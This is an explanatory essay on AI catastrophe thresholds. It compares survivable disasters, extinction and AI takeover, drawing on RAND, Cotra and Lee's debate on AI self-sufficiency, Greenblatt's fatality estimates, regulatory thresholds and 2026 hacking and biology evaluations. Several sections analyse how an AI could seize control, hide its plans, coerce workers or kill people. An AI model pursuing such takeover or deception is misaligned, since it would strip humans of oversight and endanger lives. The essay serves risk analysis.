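Beckstead similarly warns that superintelligent AI would be more likely to have the wrong goals if less careful scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world. Rivalry can also lead rulers to fund weapons programmes that they otherwise would not. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers on secret biological weapons during the Cold War, and a similar programme with better technology could be much more destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests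 that such effects on later cooperation might matter more than either the immediate harm of a catastrophe or the small chance that it causes extinction.

A disaster could also have the opposite effect. If it wrecked chip factories and power stations, it would slow AI down, and people might use the time to build better institutions. Soeren Mindermann argued this in a comment on the GiveWell post and added that people who expect institutions to be unready for advanced AI might see a large disaster as the only way to gain enough time. Beckstead replied that a disaster could hold back social progress as much as technology. It is also hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead, because nobody yet knows what work it will require, but having capable people and sound institutions when it arrives would help in almost any case.

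The disagreement is partly about what the disaster destroys. A solar storm that ruined electrical equipment but left governments on good terms might delay AI and do little harm to cooperation. An epidemic that governments blamed on each other could leave every data centre standing and end their cooperation overnight. AI-assisted attacks seem more likely to resemble the epidemic, because they involve someone to blame. (They might also serve as useful warnings and lead to stricter rules.)

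### Harms that wear a society down

The damage may also come from many smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, AI-driven disruptions weaken economies, democratic institutions and public trust over many years. An event that a healthy society would have survived then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation collapses for good.

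In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explains how one harm could make others worse. A polycrisis is a set of crises whose combined damage far exceeds the sum of what each would do alone. This can happen because the same institutions have to deal with all of them. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, for example, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. A cyberattack on hospitals would do more harm if they were already full because of an AI-designed disease. Repeated disasters can also leave people defeatist. Disinformation can stop the public from agreeing on what is wrong, and the rich may do little to help if private hospitals and gated communities protect them.

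A small model shows how this could lead to collapse. Give a society 100 units of capacity for handling emergencies. Each disaster destroys 30 units, and the society rebuilds 10 units a year until it is back to 100. If disasters come four years apart, it recovers fully every time. If they come two years apart, its capacity immediately after each one is

70, 60, 50, 40, 30, …

Suppose its power stations and hospitals need at least 40 units to keep running. The fifth disaster then shuts them down, although it is no worse than the first.

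Even so, if the disasters stop at that point, the society returns to 100 units in seven years. The collapse is permanent only if rebuilding depends on something that the disasters have destroyed. If a society with fewer than 40 units cannot rebuild, for example because it no longer has engineers or the means to train them, it will stay at 30. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one, which makes this kind of permanent collapse more plausible. But anyone who argues that the collapse would be permanent still has to explain why the survivors could not train new engineers over several generations.

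Martin makes a similar objection. The report rates this kind of gradual decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has no obvious path to an existential catastrophe. The exception is the spread of very destructive weapons, because if more and more people could build them, a weakened society might not be able to recover between attacks.

Bales has a different answer, which does not require civilisation to stay in ruins. A polycrisis could become permanent in three ways:

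- A small group could gather extreme power while other institutions were too weak to stop it, then use AI-run armies and surveillance to keep it.
- Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI that people were no longer able to take them back, which is a form of gradual disempowerment.
- An AI could seize control from a society that was too divided and exhausted to resist.

The third possibility matters most for capability floors. Bales argues that a polycrisis would reduce the ability an AI needed to take over, because people might already have given it a great deal of power and would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. An AI with a weaker desire for power might also make the attempt, since it would be less likely to fail. Earlier disasters could therefore lower the floor for takeover, perhaps to a level that existing AI had already reached.

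Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. The paper deliberately focuses on how things could go badly and mostly sets aside ways AI might help, such as by improving cyber-defence, so it can't show whether societies will become weaker overall. MacAskill expects advanced technology to make societies better at predicting and managing disease, floods and drought, though this might also help a bad government last.

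### What past recoveries show

History gives considerable support to the opposing view, that humanity recovers from disasters and they have little lasting effect. According to the estimates Beckstead cites, the Black Death killed 30 to 60 per cent of Europe's population between 1346 and 1350. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 3 to 5 per cent of the world's people, the First World War 1 to 4 per cent, and the Second World War 2 to 4 per cent. Population and technology grew far beyond their earlier levels after each of these disasters.

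Some institutions even improved after disasters. Colin Rust, another commenter on the GiveWell post, noted that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped western Europe's surviving peasants. Labour was scarce, so wages rose, and serfdom largely disappeared. After the Second World War, West Germany and Japan became prosperous democracies, and governments founded the United Nations.

But the same disasters had different effects elsewhere. In much of eastern Europe, landlords tightened serfdom in the centuries after the plague. East Germany spent four decades under a dictatorship while West Germany became a democracy. Recovery can also be slow. Rust recalled that, by some measures, world trade did not return to its level before the First World War until the 1990s. One disaster can also lead to others. The First World War arguably helped to cause the Second and made the influenza pandemic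 worse.

None of these cases is quite the right test. The Black Death came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it could not have interrupted that progress, and the three later disasters each killed no more than about 5 per cent of humanity. A disaster that killed a third of the world's people today would have no modern precedent.

Historians disagree about whether a civilisation that lost its science would develop it again. David Christian told Beckstead that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next. His evidence is that four parts of the world that had little contact with each other, including Afro-Eurasia and the Americas, developed along similar lines at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the Industrial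 Revolution depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, and that without it nobody would have invented computers or antibiotics.

Survivors would have advantages that the first inventors lacked, such as books, leftover machines and the knowledge that such machines are possible. But the coal and oil that were easiest to reach might already be gone. This debate matters less for disasters that leave most countries working, because people would not have to start again from nothing.

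The more serious difficulty is that past recoveries depended on things that advanced AI might remove. Stalin died, and his successors undid some of what he had done. Serfs could run away to a town or a less demanding lord. Conquered countries could wait for the empire that ruled them to weaken. If MacAskill is right, a ruler with advanced AI need not die, depend on people who might leave, or grow weaker. The evidence that economies recover would still hold for economies, but it would be much weaker evidence that people could get rid of their rulers.

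History still matters, because a disaster before such AI exists will happen in a world where the old causes of change still work, and a bad government may fall before it can make itself permanent. The outcome depends on whether institutions recover before the technology arrives. If they need 30 years and AI capable of locking in a government is 60 years away, the disaster may have little effect on who controls the AI. If the AI is only 10 years away, whoever gained power in the emergency may still be in charge when it arrives. In 2025 MacAskill cited a forecast from the website Metaculus that gave a 77 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045. On that forecast, a disaster in the next few years would probably leave much less than 30 years for recovery, unless it also delayed AI.

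### How much long-term risk a survivable disaster adds

A disaster matters for the long term to the extent that it raises the chance of a permanently bad future. If a disaster has a 10 per cent probability and would raise that chance by 5 percentage points, it adds 0.5 points of long-term risk. If the future would otherwise certainly go well, a 5 per cent risk that an AI takes over directly and permanently adds 5 points, ten times as much. To match that, the disaster would have to raise the chance of a permanently bad future by 50 points.

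Only the increase in the chance of a permanently bad future counts, because the future might have gone badly anyway. Suppose the disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of a permanently bad future from 20 to 25 per cent. It then adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, which is 10 per cent of the 5-point increase. Multiplying 10 per cent by the full 25 per cent gives 2.5 points, but 2 of those would exist without the disaster.

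The same correction applies to the takeover. If 20 per cent of futures would have been permanently bad anyway, a 5 per cent chance of takeover adds only 4 percentage points to the chance of a permanently bad future, because a takeover makes a difference only in the other 80 per cent.

| Chance of a permanently bad future without the event | Chance after the disaster | Risk that a 10% disaster adds | Risk that a 5% takeover adds |
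|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 0% | 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 25% | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| 20% | 60% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 60% | 80% | 2 points | 2 points |

Because the disaster is twice as likely as the takeover, the two risks are equal when the disaster spoils half of the futures that would otherwise have gone well. If it were ten times as likely, it would need to spoil only a tenth of them.

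An increase of 50 percentage points seems too large for one recoverable disaster. It would mean that survivors who had been on course for a good future now had an even chance of losing it permanently. An increase of a few points seems more plausible, since the disaster would have to lead to bad rulers, a lost war or a careless AI project, and the result would then have to last. A disaster can also lower the risk by leading to better institutions, so the increase used in the calculation has to be an average over both kinds of case.

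The forecasts from the 2022 tournament give a rough idea of how likely survivable AI disasters are compared with extinction. Subtracting the median forecast for extinction by 2100 from the median for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity gives an estimate for catastrophes that people survive. For the superforecasters, this is about 1.75 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for extinction. For the AI experts, it is about 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent. To matter as much as extinction, a survivable catastrophe would need about a 22 per cent chance of spoiling an otherwise good future on the superforecasters' figures, and about 33 per cent on the experts'.

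## Whether killing everyone is harder than taking control

A disaster that kills most people becomes an extinction only if the survivors die as well, and they may be the hardest people to reach. In 2025 a physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill every last person. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat of extinction, and they tried to prove themselves wrong. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, gives an account of it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

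The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. That makes the study useful for judging whether causing extinction requires more or less capability than taking control.

### RAND's three scenarios

RAND examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. Nuclear war looked the least likely to kill everyone. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Some people would probably also survive the nuclear winter that followed.

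A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of people and infect nearly everyone. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, about 8 million would survive even if the disease were always fatal. RAND judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves when they heard what was happening. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, and could not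 rule it out.

Some people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Enough of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though the team was unsure how AI would help cause it. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors.

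Vermeer describes all these scenarios as immensely challenging to carry out, and thinks none could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need four things:

1. The goal of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

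The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

Judging each method separately may make extinction look harder than it is. RAND notes that an attacker could combine methods, for example by following an epidemic with nuclear strikes on the remaining towns. It also notes that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people living far apart and in different circumstances would all fail to adapt.

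The fourth requirement applies more to the epidemic than to the gases. After an epidemic, the AI would have to find isolated survivors when power stations had already lost their staff. RAND expects that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly have shut down by then. Long-lived gases would keep heating the planet even after all computers had stopped, so an AI that released enough of them would not have to keep running until everyone had died.

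The first requirement is also open to question, because everyone might die without anyone intending it. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine robots that gain legal rights, take over most jobs and then win elections. Solar panels become more profitable than crops and replace them on farmland, and most people starve. They count stories in which almost everyone dies, which is a lower threshold than RAND's. Their story doesn't require an AI that aims to kill people, but it does require robots to take power before the starvation begins.

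### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied to RAND in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940 after bombing had killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, out of a population of 9 million:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%.

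In the Observatory's view, an AI would likewise need only to show enough strength to make people stop resisting, perhaps with the help of propaganda and hired workers. Once in control, it could kill everyone by any method and over any period. Taking control would therefore require much less capability than killing everyone directly.

The conquest was harder than the percentage suggests. Germany invaded with about 750,000 soldiers, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died. The Dutch commanders surrendered when Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next, because they had no effective way to stop the bombers. Germany could force a surrender with a small number of deaths because it had a very large army to back its threat, and an AI would need something just as convincing.

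The occupation of the Netherlands also ended within five years, when the Allies defeated Germany. The example shows that a conqueror can gain control with little effort, but not that it can keep control. An AI that ruled the whole world would face no foreign armies, so the Dutch experience is weak evidence of how long its rule would last.

People surrender partly because they expect to live. If the Dutch commanders had believed that Germany would kill all 9 million people whatever they did, they would have had no reason to stop fighting. An AI that planned to take control first and kill everyone later would have to hide the second part, possibly for many years.

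The German occupation of the Netherlands supports the claim that control makes killing easier. The occupiers murdered roughly three-quarters of the country's Jews, who numbered about 140,000, using population registers and the help of Dutch officials and police. But many of the others survived in hiding, even though the country was small and densely settled. Even a regime that controls a territory and is determined to kill every member of a group may not find them all in a few years.

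The Observatory answers that an AI would be in no hurry, since it might have billions of years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers a way to represent this. Let time start when AI takes over, and let m(t) be the rate at which humanity risks extinction at time t. The chance that humanity is still alive at time t is then

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent a year, humanity lasts 100 years on average and has only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 300. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 50 years, humanity has about a 49 per cent chance of surviving for ever. So extinction is certain over unlimited time only if the risk does not fall quickly. The risk might fall if, for example, the AI moved most of its industry into space and people were no longer in its way.

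### AI that could survive without people

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep it running. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI anything like today's systems would destroy itself by killing all humans. The chips it runs on last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI could practise running the whole supply chain in advance, but people would more easily notice an AI making chips than one lying about its goals.

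Ajeya Cotra of METR describes an AI without this weakness in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be clever enough to run a power station with robots, but if people never built those robots, the AI could still stop running when humans die.

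Cotra argues that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed the last person, or it would destroy itself too. In one argument collected in *Why They Disagree* (2025), this is reassuring because superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can maintain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive.

But an AI could finish killing people without being close to self-sufficient. A data centre with its own solar panels, a few repair robots and a store of spare chips might run for several years before breaking down for good, and that could be long enough to hunt down the survivors. Only an AI that wanted to go on existing would have to wait until it could mine, build and repair everything for itself.

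AI Impacts replies that an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. That makes such an AI less likely to cause extinction deliberately, but it might still be capable of doing so. A person who wanted everyone dead could also give an AI that goal, and might not care whether the AI survived.

An AI that rules people can have them maintain its machines. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for important physical work. An AI that cares about its own survival may therefore be able to take control well before it could kill everyone and keep running.

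### How soon AI could do without people

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated this with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), thinks the chance within 20 years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

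Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies much more capable. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and a prototype may need charging after an hour or two and repairs after a few days, while a person can work for decades.

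Repair matters because a self-sufficient population has to replace its robots faster than they wear out. Suppose it takes 5,000 hours of robot work to make one new robot, including mining, parts and power supply. If a robot works for 4,000 hours before it fails, each generation is 80 per cent as large as the last, and after ten generations about 11 per cent of the robots remain. If it works for 6,000 hours, each generation is 20 per cent larger, and the population grows sixfold in the same number of generations. While people are still doing some of the work, it may be hard to tell which case applies.

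Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose delivery robots were carrying lunches around a university campus six years earlier. They worked well and seemed to need no major breakthrough, yet they are still not everywhere, partly because the business was not very profitable. An AI trying to survive would not care about profit, so the example is better evidence about how fast companies will automate than about what AI could do. But an AI can't use robots until they exist, and companies that care about profit will build most of them.

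The second dispute is about tacit knowledge, the kind that workers have but never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes and leaves behind the machines and textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because nobody would know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, since demand for chips makes it valuable. She also thinks AI may become good enough at learning that it can work out the rest by trial and error.

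If everyone died, the AI would have to finish learning before its chips wore out. If it started with ten million chips and lost a seventh of them every year, it would have about 460,000 after 20 years, slightly fewer than OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. The AI might therefore survive the loss of chips even if relearning took two decades, but it would also have to keep the electricity on, and a power failure in the first month could end the attempt.

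Cotra and Lee also differ over how many people an AI-run economy would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She asks whether a later system might manage with only thousands of unskilled workers, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI could tell them what to do. Lee thinks it would probably still take tens of millions, because even if robots did 99 per cent of the work, the rest would be scattered around the world and need people on site. A mine in Chile would need someone there, for example, and other jobs involve climbing telephone poles or moving through crawl spaces.

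Lee nevertheless thinks AI could direct a whole society of willing human workers a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hopes people would not accept this. His view supports the idea that AI could rule before it could survive without people. An AI that depended on only a thousand people could perhaps pay or threaten all of them, and it would have much less reason to keep anyone else alive.

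Cotra also describes a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI might direct people and machines to develop tiny self-replicating devices, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient but thinks the technology could take decades. Becoming self-sufficient through such devices would require far more scientific ability than running existing factories.

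### How many people would die in a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt estimated in 2025 how many people would die if misaligned AI seized effectively all power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that about half of all living people would die on average, and that there would be about a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The chance of extinction comes from three sources:

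| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| AI industry expands and destroys the conditions people need to live | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| The AI kills people to win or keep power, or failed takeover attempts kill them | 5%, if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction |

In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The overall average is therefore

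(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%.

Greenblatt expects most of these AIs to be able to kill everyone. He thinks an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, probably as a side effect of its industry. But keeping people alive might slow that industry's growth by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Even a very slight wish to spare them could be enough, and he thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance the AI would have one.

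One commenter on the post put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make extinction much more likely. Another reply to Greenblatt put the expected share of people killed in a takeover at about 89 per cent. These disagreements are about what the AI would want, and they give little reason to think that an AI which already held all the power would find it difficult to kill everyone.

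Most public estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, are less useful for comparing takeover with extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control.

Greenblatt also suggests that weaker AIs might kill a larger share of people during a takeover. A very powerful AI could be sure of winning without much violence, but a weaker one might have to kill many of its opponents to have a good chance. If takeover requires relatively little capability, the first attempts could be especially deadly. But a weak AI that still needed human workers would have to avoid killing too many of them, which might prevent some attacks or cause the takeover to fail.

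### Possible orders of the floors

If AI can rule through people before it can live without them, taking control requires less capability than causing an extinction that the AI survives. This order would look more likely if AI systems began managing large human workforces while still depending on millions of people. Lee would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoid robots as a sign that people were keeping an essential role. This order would look less likely if workers regularly refused or evaded instructions from AI managers.

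Extinction could instead come before lasting control if an AI, or the people using it, did not care whether the AI survived. Such an AI would still have to reach isolated communities or make the planet uninhabitable. This order would be more likely if AI improved much faster at biology and chemistry than at planning and managing people, while defences stayed weak. Better disease surveillance, monitoring of dangerous gases and well-supplied refuges would all raise the minimum capability needed to cause extinction, but would do much less to stop an AI from taking control by persuasion or through the economy.

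Killing everyone and taking permanent control might also require similar levels of capability. If tens of millions of workers could always bring down an AI ruler by refusing to work, its control would not be secure until it no longer needed them. By then it could survive killing everyone. A mine, a power station and a chip factory that all ran for a year without human help would be strong evidence that AI was approaching this point, especially if robots did the repairs. So would cheaper, longer-lasting robots with better hands. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of work that keeps AI running and count how many people could die today without affecting it. Repeating the count every year would show how quickly AI was becoming less dependent on people.

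## What AI systems of 2026 can do at each level of harm

No AI system of 2026 could keep its own chips and power supply running without people. But the best ones can break into a hardened company network without human help, and they outscore most virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. This seems to fit the view that AI will become capable of smaller harms before larger ones. How well it fits depends on how closely each test resembles the harm itself. The thresholds governments and companies judge the results against are also mostly set at harms far smaller than mass deaths or permanent disempowerment.

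### Legal and company thresholds

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly specifies that the harm must come from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people, but the final version uses California's figures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

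These thresholds are low enough that an accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify. The 2022 forecasting tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times as many people. The $1 billion figure is also below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues' scale classifies an event as a bounded loss of control rather than a deviation. A low threshold makes sense in a law about reporting and transparency, because legislators want companies to prepare before anything worse happens. But an AI that reaches it may still fall far short of the capability needed to cause mass deaths.

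SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, but only if this could lead to deaths, injuries or damage on the same scale, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An AI that escaped its developer's control and gradually gained influence, without hurting anyone or destroying anything, would fall outside the definition. The European Union's code of practice treats loss of control as a danger in its own right, one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

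OpenAI defines two main capability levels, High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards at each. The table compares its levels for biology and hacking with the legal thresholds.

| Threshold | What reaches it | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage | A disaster that may be quite small |
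| EU code of practice | Any of four systemic risks | Both mass casualties and loss of control, which need not be permanent |
| OpenAI, biology: High | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known severe threat | Mass casualties |
| OpenAI, biology: Critical | Help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without people | Mass casualties, possibly on a larger scale |
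| OpenAI, hacking: Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Infrastructure failure |

Other companies have set similar thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy included one for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological or similar weapon. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework addressed loss of control more directly, with levels for a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. None of these thresholds describes an AI that people could never remove from power, so reaching all of them would not show that a model could end human control for good.

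### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI found that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower is closer to infrastructure because it simulates an industrial control system.

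AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs, the times and the costs.

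| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve do not mean that the model would always succeed. A model that broke in 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of twelve successes in a row:

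0.78^12 ≈ 5%.

Even so, a 78 per cent success rate on a hardened network would be very high, and the change from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance.

The conditions are a better reason for caution. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The missing security team probably matters most, because over 15 hours real defenders might notice the intruder, shut it out and repair the flaw it used. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge, since without the extra access the models might have found another way in or might have failed.

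OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking before releasing it in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests on widely used software, in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. In one test, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, though the browser lacked some of its usual protections. It took another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version. In the other, it broke the security of an operating system within 12 hours.

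Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, are less clear. In its largest test, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, called Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These findings can both be right, since "hardened" covers a wide range. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either break into *many* hardened critical systems (a browser and an operating system are only two) or plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is fairly good evidence for the second condition, and AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's rating. But neither condition requires the model to stay in a network after the network's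 owners have discovered it, which an AI would have to do to keep a power grid down or hold on to power.

### From a break-in to a long, deadly outage

To cause a long outage, an attacker that has entered a power company's computers would still have to reach the equipment that produces or delivers electricity, understand it well enough to stop it, and do damage that engineers could not soon repair. To extend the outage across a country, it would also have to do this at many companies before the others could protect themselves or send help.

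People are often good at repairing damage. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand.

But an outage of a few days can kill more than 50 people. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity, many of them for days. State officials counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. An AI-assisted attack that cut power for only a few days in similar weather could therefore pass California's threshold.

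OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios for hacking include disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on widely used software and the international financial system. For each scenario, OpenAI considers whether GPT-6 Astra reduces the skill, time, cost or effort an attacker would need. A model might meet that lower standard by helping a skilled team before it could cause the disaster alone. In Irregular's short tests, the model succeeded 100 per cent of the time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52 per cent of the time at evading defences. That weakness would matter more in an attack on a power company than it did on an unmonitored network.

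Cost is unlikely to protect anyone, since a thousand runs like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000 at the median price, which many criminal groups could afford. But each attempt on a real company would give someone a chance to notice it and warn other companies.

Reports of real attacks suggest that criminals still use AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses. In early November, British officials said that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and the tools gave attackers no ability they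 would normally lack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

In NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, the agency's head predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack might close a hospital's booking system for a day or black out a region for a month, so the prediction gives little idea of how soon AI could help cause a long outage.

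### Help with biological weapons

The evidence on biology is more mixed. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical, which means it treats the model as able to help a novice with a known threat but not to help an expert create a new one. The four tests that inform the High rating cover practical laboratory problems, because OpenAI thinks a lack of hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. The model refuses some questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper limit on its score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

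| Test | Human comparison | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on published procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on unwritten know-how | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on unpublished procedures | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

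In the first, second and fourth tests, the threshold is the score that only a fifth of the experts would beat. GPT-6 Astra clearly passed two of the four tests. It passed the test of unwritten know-how only because refusals were counted as correct, and it failed the test on published procedures even with refusals counted that way. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to tell the best models apart. It calls the High rating a precaution and says that studies in real laboratories might change it.

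An AI model that can answer questions about an experiment may not help a novice carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that measured this practical help more directly. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, or about four people compared with five.

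With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it is consistent with anything from a slight reduction in success to a substantial improvement. It provides little evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which is more than a year newer.

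Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those test results are a good reason for caution, but they are weaker evidence that a novice could already cause mass deaths with AI help.

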